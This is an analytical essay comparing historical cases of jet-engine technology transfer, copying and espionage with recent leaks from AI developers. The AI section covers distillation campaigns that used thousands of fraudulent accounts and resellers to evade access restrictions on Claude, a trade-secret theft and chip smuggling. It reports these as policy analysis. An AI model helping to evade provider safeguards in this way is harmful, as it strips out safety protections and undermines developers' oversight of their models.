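China has not caught up with the United States. Reliable WS-10s came more than 30 years after the F110. If the WS-15 is only now reaching squadrons, it is about 20 years behind the F119. That would mean the gap has narrowed, but the United States has since put the F135 into service. Thrust is also the easiest measure to match. According to Army Recognition, gas enters the WS-15's turbine at about 1,580°C, below the 1,650°C that modern high-performance engines can exceed, and the F119 has been in service for two decades.

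Collins and Erickson forecast in 2011 that China would need five to ten years to mass-produce first-rate engines for stealth fighters. More than fifteen years later, the WS-15 engine has still not clearly met that standard. But China can equip a large air force without the WS-15. Collins and Erickson suggested that an air force with unreliable engines might need about 200 Su-27-type fighters to do the work of 100 F-15s. China can now build the extra aircraft and engines without asking Russia, and it will learn from flying them.

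## Which mattered most: designs, people or production experience?

China bought, licensed, copied and stole engine technology for decades before it could equip its air force with its own engines. Soviet factories were mass-producing a British engine two and a half years after the first one arrived in the Soviet Union. The difference could come from what each country received, what it could already do, or how much harder jet engines had become to make in the meantime.

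### The cases side by side

The table counts years from the arrival of foreign help or, for the WS-10, from the start of the Chinese programme. "Reliable" is a loose standard, meaning either regular service or a long endurance test.

| Case and starting date | What arrived | What the recipient already made | Years to a first working copy | Years to reliable production or parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
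| Whittle engine, United States, 1941 | One engine, drawings, a visit by the designer | Superchargers with hot turbines | 0.5 | Under 3, with a stronger engine of its own |
| BMW team, France, 1945 | 120 to 200 engineers | Piston engines | 2.5 | About 6 |
| B-29 bomber, Soviet Union, 1945 | Three flyable aircraft | Bombers, and engines descended from Wright's | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Junkers and BMW teams, Soviet Union, 1946 | About 600 people and their machine tools | Copies of German jets | About 4, for a turboprop | More than 7 |
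| Nene and Derwent, Soviet Union, 1947 | 55 engines, maintenance training | Copies of German jets | Under 1 | 2.5 for quantity, about 6 for similar metals |
| Sapphire, United States, 1950 | Licence, drawings, designers' help | Piston engines | About 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Sidewinder missile, Soviet Union, 1958 | One missile, perhaps plans | Larger guided missiles | 2 | 4 |
| Spey, China, 1975 | Licence, tools, training for 400 people | Soviet designs of the 1950s | 28, to certification | More than 30 |
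| Su-27 airframe, China, 1995 | Assembly lines, advisers in the factory | Older Soviet-type fighters | Began with assembly | Under 10 |
| WS-10, China, 1980s | Russian engines to take apart | Modified Soviet engines | About 20 | More than 30 |
| Hacked airliner-engine files, China, 2010 | Files | Fighter engines | Test flights by 2023, link to the theft unproved | Not yet |

The kind of help a recipient gets predicts little by itself about how quickly it succeeds. GE, Curtiss-Wright and the Xian factory each worked on a British engine with British permission. GE needed less than 3 years, Curtiss-Wright 4 to 5, and Xian more than 30. The Soviet Union copied the Nene without permission and was quicker than Curtiss-Wright and Xian. A recipient's earlier products are a better guide, though not a perfect one, since Pratt & Whitney had made only piston engines and still mastered the Nene.

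The table cannot separate the effect of harder technology from that of a weaker recipient, because every row before 1960 describes the United States, France or the Soviet Union and every later row describes China. Both probably played a part. China took longer than the Soviet Union to copy even the simple Sidewinder. But India and Japan also spent decades trying to build a modern fighter engine, so China was not alone in finding this difficult.

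### One engine, several recipients

Britain also sent Nene and Derwent engines to Argentina, as part of repaying its wartime debts. The Pulqui-II, an Argentine fighter powered by a Nene, first flew in 1950. It was roughly equal to the MiG-15, according to Sirrs's *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*. Argentina even had a team of about 60 German specialists, which the MiG's designers lacked. Its leader, Kurt Tank, had designed one of Germany's main wartime fighters.

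Argentina built five prototypes, one of them a glider, and lost three in crashes. In December 1956 its air force chose the American F-86 instead. By then the MiG-15 had been in squadron service for seven years.

The Argentine government insisted on making as much of the aircraft as possible at home, except for the engine, and poor parts and inexperienced technicians delayed the work. When Tank arrived, the government moved most of the engineers from its previous jet project elsewhere, so few Argentines with jet experience were there to learn from the Germans. Some who stayed found the Germans reluctant to share what they knew. Export earnings then fell, and a coup in 1955 removed Juan Perón, the president who had wanted the aircraft. Argentina and the Soviet Union therefore differed in money and politics as well as in factories, but the comparison still shows that a good engine and a good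 design team are not enough to guarantee success.

### The same engineers in different countries

Ferdinand Brandner, the Austrian who had led the Junkers group at Kuibyshev, later recruited some 250 German and Austrian specialists to build a fighter engine in Egypt. The engine, the E-300, first ran in June 1963. India joined the project because it needed an engine for its own fighter, the Marut, which it wanted to fly at twice the speed of sound. In trials with the E-300, the Marut could not fly faster than 1.1 times the speed of sound. Egypt stopped work on the fighter that was to use the engine, and India recalled its team two months later, in July 1969.

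In the Soviet Union, Brandner's group had drawn on alloy makers, research institutes and a government that badly wanted a long-range bomber. Egypt imported nearly all the parts, tools and materials. Its air force could also buy the Soviet MiG-21 on good terms, and it needed aircraft at once after Israel destroyed most of its fleet in 1967.

Tank moved from Argentina to India, taking on 18 German designers instead of 60. This time he agreed that his team would design the Marut while Indian staff built the prototypes and ran production. The state manufacturer had repaired Allied aircraft during the war and built British jets since. It made 145 Maruts, which served until 1990. The aircraft never reached its intended speed, because India never found it a suitable engine. The factory's experience is a likely reason that India, with fewer Germans, got an aircraft into service where Argentina had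 failed. Sirrs chose all three countries because their programmes disappointed, so we can learn from them what goes wrong, but not how often.

### Machines with and without teachers

The cleanest evidence on what teaching adds to machinery and blueprints comes from Chinese steel plants. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial plants, known as the 156 Projects. Each was to receive Soviet machinery, blueprints and experts, who were expected to stay about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and taught supervisors quality control and planning. The programme ran late, so when the two countries fell out in 1960 and the aid stopped, some steel plants had received machinery and training, some only machinery, and some nothing.

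Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed these plants for four decades. The three groups had looked alike beforehand and had been improving at similar rates, so the timing of the split was almost random. For about six years, plants with only the machinery did better than plants with nothing, but their lead then shrank and had disappeared after 20 years. Plants that also had the training were about 20 percent ahead of the machinery-only plants within 20 years and about 50 percent ahead after 40.

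A lead of that size means growing about 1 percent a year faster, which would be hard to notice in any single year. The lead lasted because the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced the Soviet machines when those became obsolete. Plants that had received only machinery did these things no more often than plants that had received nothing.

The plants that received only machinery had modern equipment and designs, but their advantage still faded. Engine factories probably need teaching even more than steelworks do, because engines have much finer tolerances. But the experts had come to teach as much as they could, which few sellers of engines have done, so the result shows the value of generous teaching. A few weeks of courses, such as the Xian workers took in Britain, might achieve much less.

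### The argument from complexity

Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli of the Swiss university ETH Zurich offer a general explanation for the slow Chinese cases. An imitator saves time and money only if it can quickly learn the skills to use a foreign design and the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon goes out of date. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

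A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two parts could interfere with each other, an aircraft with 500 parts would have about 125,000 pairs to check, and one with 300,000 parts would have 45 billion. Most pairs of parts never interact, so the real number is far smaller, but the number of possible faults still grows much faster than the number of parts. Software has grown even more, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

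Military technology has become harder to copy. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, started making aircraft engines in the First World War and was delivering a reliable one within a year, because cars and aircraft needed similar tools and skills. Military production has since become too specialised for such a switch. An American spy ring led by John Walker helped Moscow learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

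As aircraft grew more complex, the knowledge behind them also became spread across more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from a modern programme takes only a fragment of that knowledge. Much of what the engineers know is also tacit, and Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

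To test the theory, they chose two cases in which older ideas about imitation predict the opposite result. Germany had few advantages when it set out to copy HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its naval programme, had obstructed research on turbines, and its shipyards kept working on old designs for two years after learning of the new type. China seemed to have many advantages when it tried to match the American F-22. Its military budget rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017, it could buy foreign engines and tools, and its hackers had taken American data.

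Germany caught up with Britain in warship technology in three to five years. By about 1911 German firms were making modern turbines without foreign partners, and their 6-inch armour plate protected a ship about as well as 8-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British ships hit with 2.45 percent of their shells and German ships with 2.3 percent. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began, and still had weaker engines and poorer stealth than the American F-22.

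The two cases differ in country as well as weapon. Germany already had excellent industries related to the one it needed. Krupp, the German steel and arms maker, produced some of the world's best armour and guns, and Germany's chemical industry made better propellants than Britain's. China in the 1990s had no equivalent for turbine blades or flight software. Gilli and Gilli reply in effect that this supports their argument, because a country building a modern fighter can borrow less from its related industries. Two cases are too few to show how much of the contrast came from the weapons and how much from the countries.

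Their evidence on cost and time is also weaker than they suggest. They put the J-20's price at $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for the F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. They also treat the fact that the J-20 took about as long to develop as the F-22 as a failure of imitation. But Chinese designers began with far less experience of modern fighters than American ones had, so taking the same time was some achievement.

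### Two products their makers struggled to remake

If much of the knowledge is in people and routines, even the original maker should lose some of it when production stops. Gilli and Gilli give two American examples.

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. Weapons plants made it in the 1980s, and in the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the warheads, needed more to refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead. By then almost all the experts had retired or left, and few records of the process survived, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The government had also dismantled the old production line except for a small pilot plant.

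The agency built a new facility, and in March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for a substitute material and $24 million to keep the idle assembly plant ready.

In 2009 the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank, in a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). A Los Alamos laboratory article from the same year suggests how the agency could have kept the recipe and still failed. The new process made a purer material than the old one, as TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts, but the warhead turned out to need the old impurity. The workers of the 1980s may not have known that the impurity mattered, in which case even interviewing all of them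 would not have been enough.

Tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay, which GAO blamed mainly on the agency's poor management. The new facility opened about a year late, almost exactly the length of the final delay, and the agency had made too little use of the pilot plant. The agency also solved the problem, and it says the new Fogbank is as good as the old.

The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011. An Air Force study finished in late 2016 estimated that restarting production would cost $9.87 billion before building any aircraft. Gilli and Gilli present this as what it would cost a country to copy its own technology. The study, which Rogoway and Trevithick (2018) obtained and summarised in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study*, supports a narrower conclusion.

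| Part of the restart cost | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Redesigning four subsystems | 5.77 |
| Additional government costs | 1.50 |
| Requalifying suppliers of parts and materials | 1.22 |
| Other restart costs | 1.16 |
| Refurbishing tools | 0.23 |

Nearly 60 percent of the money would have gone to redesign. The radar and engine were out of production, the software needed replacing, and the fourth item was a reserve for a system the Air Force had not yet identified. These costs reflect obsolete parts more than forgotten skills. Supplier and other restart costs, about $2.4 billion together, come closer to measuring the cost of lost experience.

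The tools were cheap to restore because the Air Force had kept about 95 percent of them. At Congress's request, RAND drew up a plan in 2011 to store them so that production could resume. The Air Force also worried that more F-22s would take money from the F-35, and Rogoway and Trevithick suspect that it had decided against a restart before the study began. The $10 billion estimate is therefore on the high side, and it is a poor guide to what a foreign copier would spend.

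### The critics

Robert Farley, an American professor who debated the Gillis in The Diplomat, pointed out that China may trail the United States in stealth but leads every other country. The Gillis answered that second place may be worth little, since tiny faults can cancel most of a stealth fighter's value. Likewise, a one-in-a-thousand chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Their answer is strong for a fight between the J-20 and the F-22, but much weaker for a war with a country that has no stealth fighters and fewer modern radars.

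Political scientists also objected that a determined state will find a way. In an interview for The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli told Gady that determination cannot replace the years it takes to master a process, and gave China's spending on engines as an example. He added that stolen designs may be out of date, and may not explain how to join the parts or produce the materials. He and Andrea Gilli, who was also interviewed, said that engineers and managers in defence companies had largely agreed with them.

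Gilli and Gilli had quoted Michael Horowitz among the scholars who thought specific technologies easy to copy, and he had warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh debated the Gillis in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the same journal as the Gillis' original article.

Horowitz's older position and the Gillis' theory are partly about different weapons. A missile or a small drone may well be easy to steal and copy, as the Sidewinder was, while a fighter engine is not. The disagreement matters most for weapons between these extremes.

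### China's engines in 2026 as a test

Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and for a fraction of the money, though they did not claim it was "destined to fail". The slow development of the WS-10 supports their argument, and its successor, the WS-15, has met similar trouble. The EurAsian Times (2026) quotes Abraham Abrams, a writer on the J-20, who says that the WS-15's single-crystal blades proved "particularly difficult to mass produce".

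Some of their more specific judgments were soon out of date. Early in 2019 they took the Russian engines on J-20s at the Zhuhai show as a sign that China did not trust its own engines, and they thought China was unlikely to narrow the gap soon. Within about two years, China's air force was using Chinese engines in most new fighters.

The WS-15, the engine originally intended for the J-20, is the better test. *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production* (Kadidal and Narayanan) reports that an official at AECC, the engine's maker, has called it ready for mass production. 19FortyFive (2026) describes production at a limited rate, with wider use expected in 2026 and 2027. The J-20As that appeared at Zhuhai in 2026 still lacked it. If every squadron had a working WS-15 by 2030, that would be later than China planned, but it would mean that imitation and persistence had succeeded.

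That supports the theory, but the theory does not say how long the delay should last, so almost any date of success would fit it. A government deciding how much to spend on secrecy needs to know whether an adversary is five years behind or thirty. The engine cases suggest about thirty for a country starting from 1950s designs. The J-20 took twenty years, which suggests a shorter delay for a country that also keeps its money and attention on one aircraft.

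### What distorts the comparison

Some of the speed that seems due to skill was due to money and demand. The Soviet factories that copied the Nene had large orders, while the Xian factory had too few orders to learn much from building the Spey.

Whether a copier reaches parity also depends on how much the leader improves in the meantime. China copied the Russian Su-27, but Russia kept developing the aircraft, so in 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, a much improved version.

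Well-known cases are an unrepresentative sample too. People remember the MiG-15 and the Tu-4 because they worked. Failed copies such as Egypt's engine are less famous, so capture and purchase probably look more effective than they were. Court cases make theft look less effective than it was, because they leave out thieves who were never caught. The East German data avoid this problem because they come from the Stasi's own records and include informants who had not been exposed, but they leave out aerospace.

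### A verdict on each channel

Production experience mattered most for jet engines. Recipients that were already making something similar, and had orders to keep making it, learned from almost any kind of help. Experienced people came next, because they could shorten a factory's learning. Designs alone mattered least, though they mattered a great deal for simple products and for recipients that could nearly do the work already.

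Licensed production with teachers in the factory was the best single channel for learning to manufacture. It worked for the Su-27 airframe, and evidence from the steel plants shows that the lasting gain came from the teaching. But countries seldom learned to design the next product this way, and sellers withheld the technology for the engine's hot section.

Engineers who moved in groups could start an industry where skilled factories already existed, as in France. In Argentina and Egypt they could not make up for missing suppliers, money and customers. A single recruited engineer was most useful to a firm that already had everything else it needed.

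The Defense Science Board was right that buying finished engines was usually a weak way to learn. The Nene was an exception because it was simple and Soviet factories were ready to build it. Mechanics also learned from overhauling the engines, a slower benefit that the Board's ranking missed.

Captured hardware helped rivals a lot with the Sidewinder, less with the B-29 and, as far as anyone can show, least with the F-117. Published science was open to every country, and Ufimtsev's book helped the United States more than the Soviet Union, where he wrote it.

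Human spies probably saved their countries years in some industries, and saved the most time where the technological gap was small. There is no good evidence that spying alone gave any country a reliable jet engine. Conclusions about hacking are the most tentative, because the newest thefts are the least documented and Chinese engine makers have no reason to describe what they used.

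## What has already leaked from AI developers?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the strongest AI models, have fewer physical secrets than engine makers. Their most valuable product is a set of files containing a model's weights, the vast number of internal values set during training.

The developer also has things that are not in a copy of the weights. Its training know-how is the methods, code and practical judgment that turn data and computing power into a strong model. Its data includes text, computer code and worked examples that teach a model particular skills. Its staff remember which experiments failed, much as engine designers remember which blades cracked. Its chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, do the arithmetic in data centres. Its outputs are the answers that customers see, so it cannot keep them secret while selling them.

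By December 2026 rivals had collected outputs in the largest volume.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger "teacher" model many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

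Distillation passes on the skills that the teacher's answers demonstrate, but the student has its own weights and is not a copy of the teacher. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts Chinese teams short of computing power because they can keep the answer to an expensive query and reuse it for training.

Chinese researchers have described doing this in their own papers. In November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. The group used these examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using two OpenAI models to generate training material for smaller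 Qwen models.

A separate Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that military researchers had also trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### The campaigns against Claude

American companies allege that Chinese firms do the same on a far larger scale and through fake accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it reported that three Chinese firms had bought access through resellers, mainly to copy Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

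MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 percent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Nene engine that Soviet engineers bought and copied was a design that Rolls-Royce was already replacing, but a company distilling a rival's models can switch to the latest public one in a day.

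Other American companies made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google had documented attempts against its Gemini models.

In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September Anthropic published a much higher count for Alibaba in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

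| Disclosed | Accused firm | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not given | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | More than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |

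The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping months. The later one is five times higher, either because traffic rose sharply in the summer or because Anthropic had found more of it. Anthropic reported disrupting campaigns by seven China-based laboratories since February. It also reported that Alibaba had used the material to train three generations of Qwen.

Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build the company's infrastructure for developing models, according to Anthropic. This is more like having a foreign adviser in the factory than taking apart a finished engine, because Claude helped with the process of making models.

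Chinese AI developers have also leaked their customers' confidential information to an American company. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its replies. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, including material from large multinationals and from people or organizations linked to states.

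### The American advisory and China's reply

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the distillation had involved billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) across millions of exchanges since late 2024, Caixin Global (2026) reports. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

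The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the US agencies' accusations against each firm. The agencies said DeepSeek's campaigns began in late 2024 and Moonshot's in mid-2025. By their account, Z.AI had queried OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus and had collected billions of tokens by mid-2026. DeepSeek had startled investors by reporting that it spent about $5.6 million to train its V3 model. The agencies objected that this figure left out the cost of distilled data. It also left out earlier research, because it covered only the final training run.

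The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

No court has tested these accusations. Anthropic has reasons to stress the problem, because it sells the models in question and supports limits on chip sales to China, which it argues distillation undermines. Its evidence is still fairly specific. The company matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the firm's published product plans. The advisory is less independent than it looks, because the agencies probably relied on evidence from the same companies.

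China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered the charges that summer, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and American officials accused it of distillation. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, presumably to argue that there was too little time to copy them. That argument is weak if Anthropic is right about MiniMax's 24-hour switch.

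The ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but said distillation was common in both countries. Its denial is hard to reconcile with the paper in which Alibaba's researchers described training on OpenAI outputs. Chinese officials were milder in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and told US Commerce Department officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

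### How much does distillation explain?

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, or about 2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Long coding sessions could make the true total several times higher. Even then, distillation would not replace training a capable general model on ordinary text, which takes many chips.

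But developers teach reasoning, coding and tool use in later training stages that need much less data, and a few hundred billion tokens from the best available teacher model is a lot for those stages. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a student model can improve substantially with fewer exchanges than these firms collected.

Distillation probably helped Chinese firms follow quickly in the skills customers pay for, but they probably could not have used it without strong models of their own. Neither side has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without American outputs, which would settle the matter. As with reverse engineering, how much the recipient gains from distillation depends on its own ability. The East German industries that gained most from spying were also those already close to the leader.

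### Linwei Ding's files

The best-documented theft of files from an AI developer involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. He began copying confidential documents while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

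The files that a former Google worker stole for a Chinese firm described systems for training AI models. Prosecutors classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets on how Google designs, builds and organises the specialised chips in its supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The charges covered hardware and the software platform that runs it, but not the theft of a model's weights.

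By 2023 Ding was chief executive of Zhisuan, a company he had founded in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he planned to help China reach internationally competitive computing power.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. A second indictment in February 2025 raised the total to 14, seven of them for economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on every count after an 11-day trial.

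On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. The seven theft convictions stood. The judge described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term is about half what Xiaoqing Zheng received in the GE turbine seal case. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret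 theft*.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. The law it used covers foreigners who benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the department did not have to show that China's government had gained anything.

Prosecutors also did not need to prove that anyone had built a computer from the files. Someone with chip designs, like someone with engine drawings, still needs a factory able to make the product. The software that coordinates thousands of chips is easier to reuse, but engineers would have to adapt it to different hardware. Zhisuan planned to adapt Google's platform to Chinese needs, but there is no public evidence that it succeeded.

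### Other files and people

Some alleged thefts are between American firms. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok models before joining OpenAI. If xAI's account is right, the case shows how much one employee can take from a leading developer, whether to a domestic rival or a foreign one.

Chinese companies can also gain knowledge by hiring their rivals' researchers. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead research on its AI models. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. These were ordinary job changes, but a researcher who knows which training methods a leading company tried and abandoned can save a new employer months of experiments without taking any files.

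The aviation cases suggest that such hires help most when the employer already has the other resources it needs. Anselm Franz achieved more at Lycoming, which could draw on American suppliers, than Ferdinand Brandner's whole team did in Egypt. ByteDance and Tencent are more like Lycoming because they have large engineering staffs, data and money, though American rules limit the chips they can buy.

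### Smuggled chips

In September 2022 the US government banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China, and buyers soon found ways around the ban. The largest smuggling case made public by the end of 2025 was Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced that December. It said a network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty in October, and prosecutors charged two other men. According to prosecutors, workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

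At roughly $25,000 to $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 to 6,500 chips. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips, weakened to comply with export rules, for the final training run of V3. The network therefore handled enough chips to train a model like V3, although some of them never reached China. The leading American developers now train on far larger clusters, so a single network of this size could not have supplied a Chinese developer with enough chips to match them.

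In March 2026 American prosecutors announced a bigger case, involving servers from the US manufacturer Super Micro. Fortune called it a $2.5 billion scandal in a headline. The total number of smuggled chips is unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in the previous year.

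Chinese military bodies have kept using restricted Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters review of papers, tenders and patents, published in the Taipei Times (2025). Some of the patents dated from as late as June 2025. The documents do not show when the chips left the United States, so the chips could have been stockpiled before the ban. The same doubt applies to most sightings of American chips in China.

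A smuggled chip can be used immediately, like the Nenes that powered the MiG-15 prototype. Soviet factories took the Nene apart and copied it, but the buyer of a smuggled chip cannot do the same without a chip factory as advanced as the one that made it. Each chip also serves only one user at a time, whereas a leaked file can go to everyone.

### What developers publish themselves

Developers have also made public a large part of what rivals needed. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Ufimtsev's book on edge waves went unused in the Soviet Union because the country lacked computers and a customer for it, but readers of the transformer paper in the United States and China had both.

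Some companies publish whole models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army's leading research academy had used a Llama model to build a military chatbot. Because the weights were public, the researchers did not need spies or fake accounts to get them. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them in China.

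Most of China's leading AI laboratories have released details of their models and sell access for much less than their American rivals charge, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models by July 2026.

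According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off their access to such models. The White House has tried to treat access and distillation as separate issues. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July it backed open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

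In practice the two are hard to separate. If a Chinese firm trains a model partly on Claude's answers and then publishes the weights, anyone can use the skills the model gained, including American start-ups. Anthropic adds that the safeguards it builds into Claude, such as refusals to help with biological weapons, do not carry over to the new model. No aviation leak spread in quite this way, because a country that had copied an engine could not give every other country a working one for free.

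### Has any state stolen a leading model's weights?

As of December 2026, no state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The September advisory, the most detailed official accusation against Chinese AI firms, is about model outputs, and Ding's case is about chips and software.

Weights have leaked, though. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama models to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was among the strongest of its day. Both leaked after the developer had given copies to outsiders, and no spy is known to have been involved.

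The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had also entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual. They told staff but not the public or the FBI, so outsiders learned of the breach only from the press, more than a year later.

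That delay is a reason not to treat the absence of confirmed thefts as strong evidence that none has happened. A state that had stolen weights would want to keep using them secretly, and the victim might not notice the theft or might tell only its government. The public also learned of intrusions into American aircraft programmes largely through press reports and leaked documents.

The distillation campaigns offer some indirect evidence about whether Claude's weights have leaked. A company that had the weights could run the model on its own computers instead of opening thousands of fake accounts and losing them when Anthropic noticed. If Anthropic's figures are right, Alibaba was paying for nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak, so it almost certainly did not have the weights of the models it was querying. It is much harder to rule out that an intelligence service holds stolen weights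 and has not shared them with Alibaba.

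## Can model weights and capabilities be kept from a rival state?

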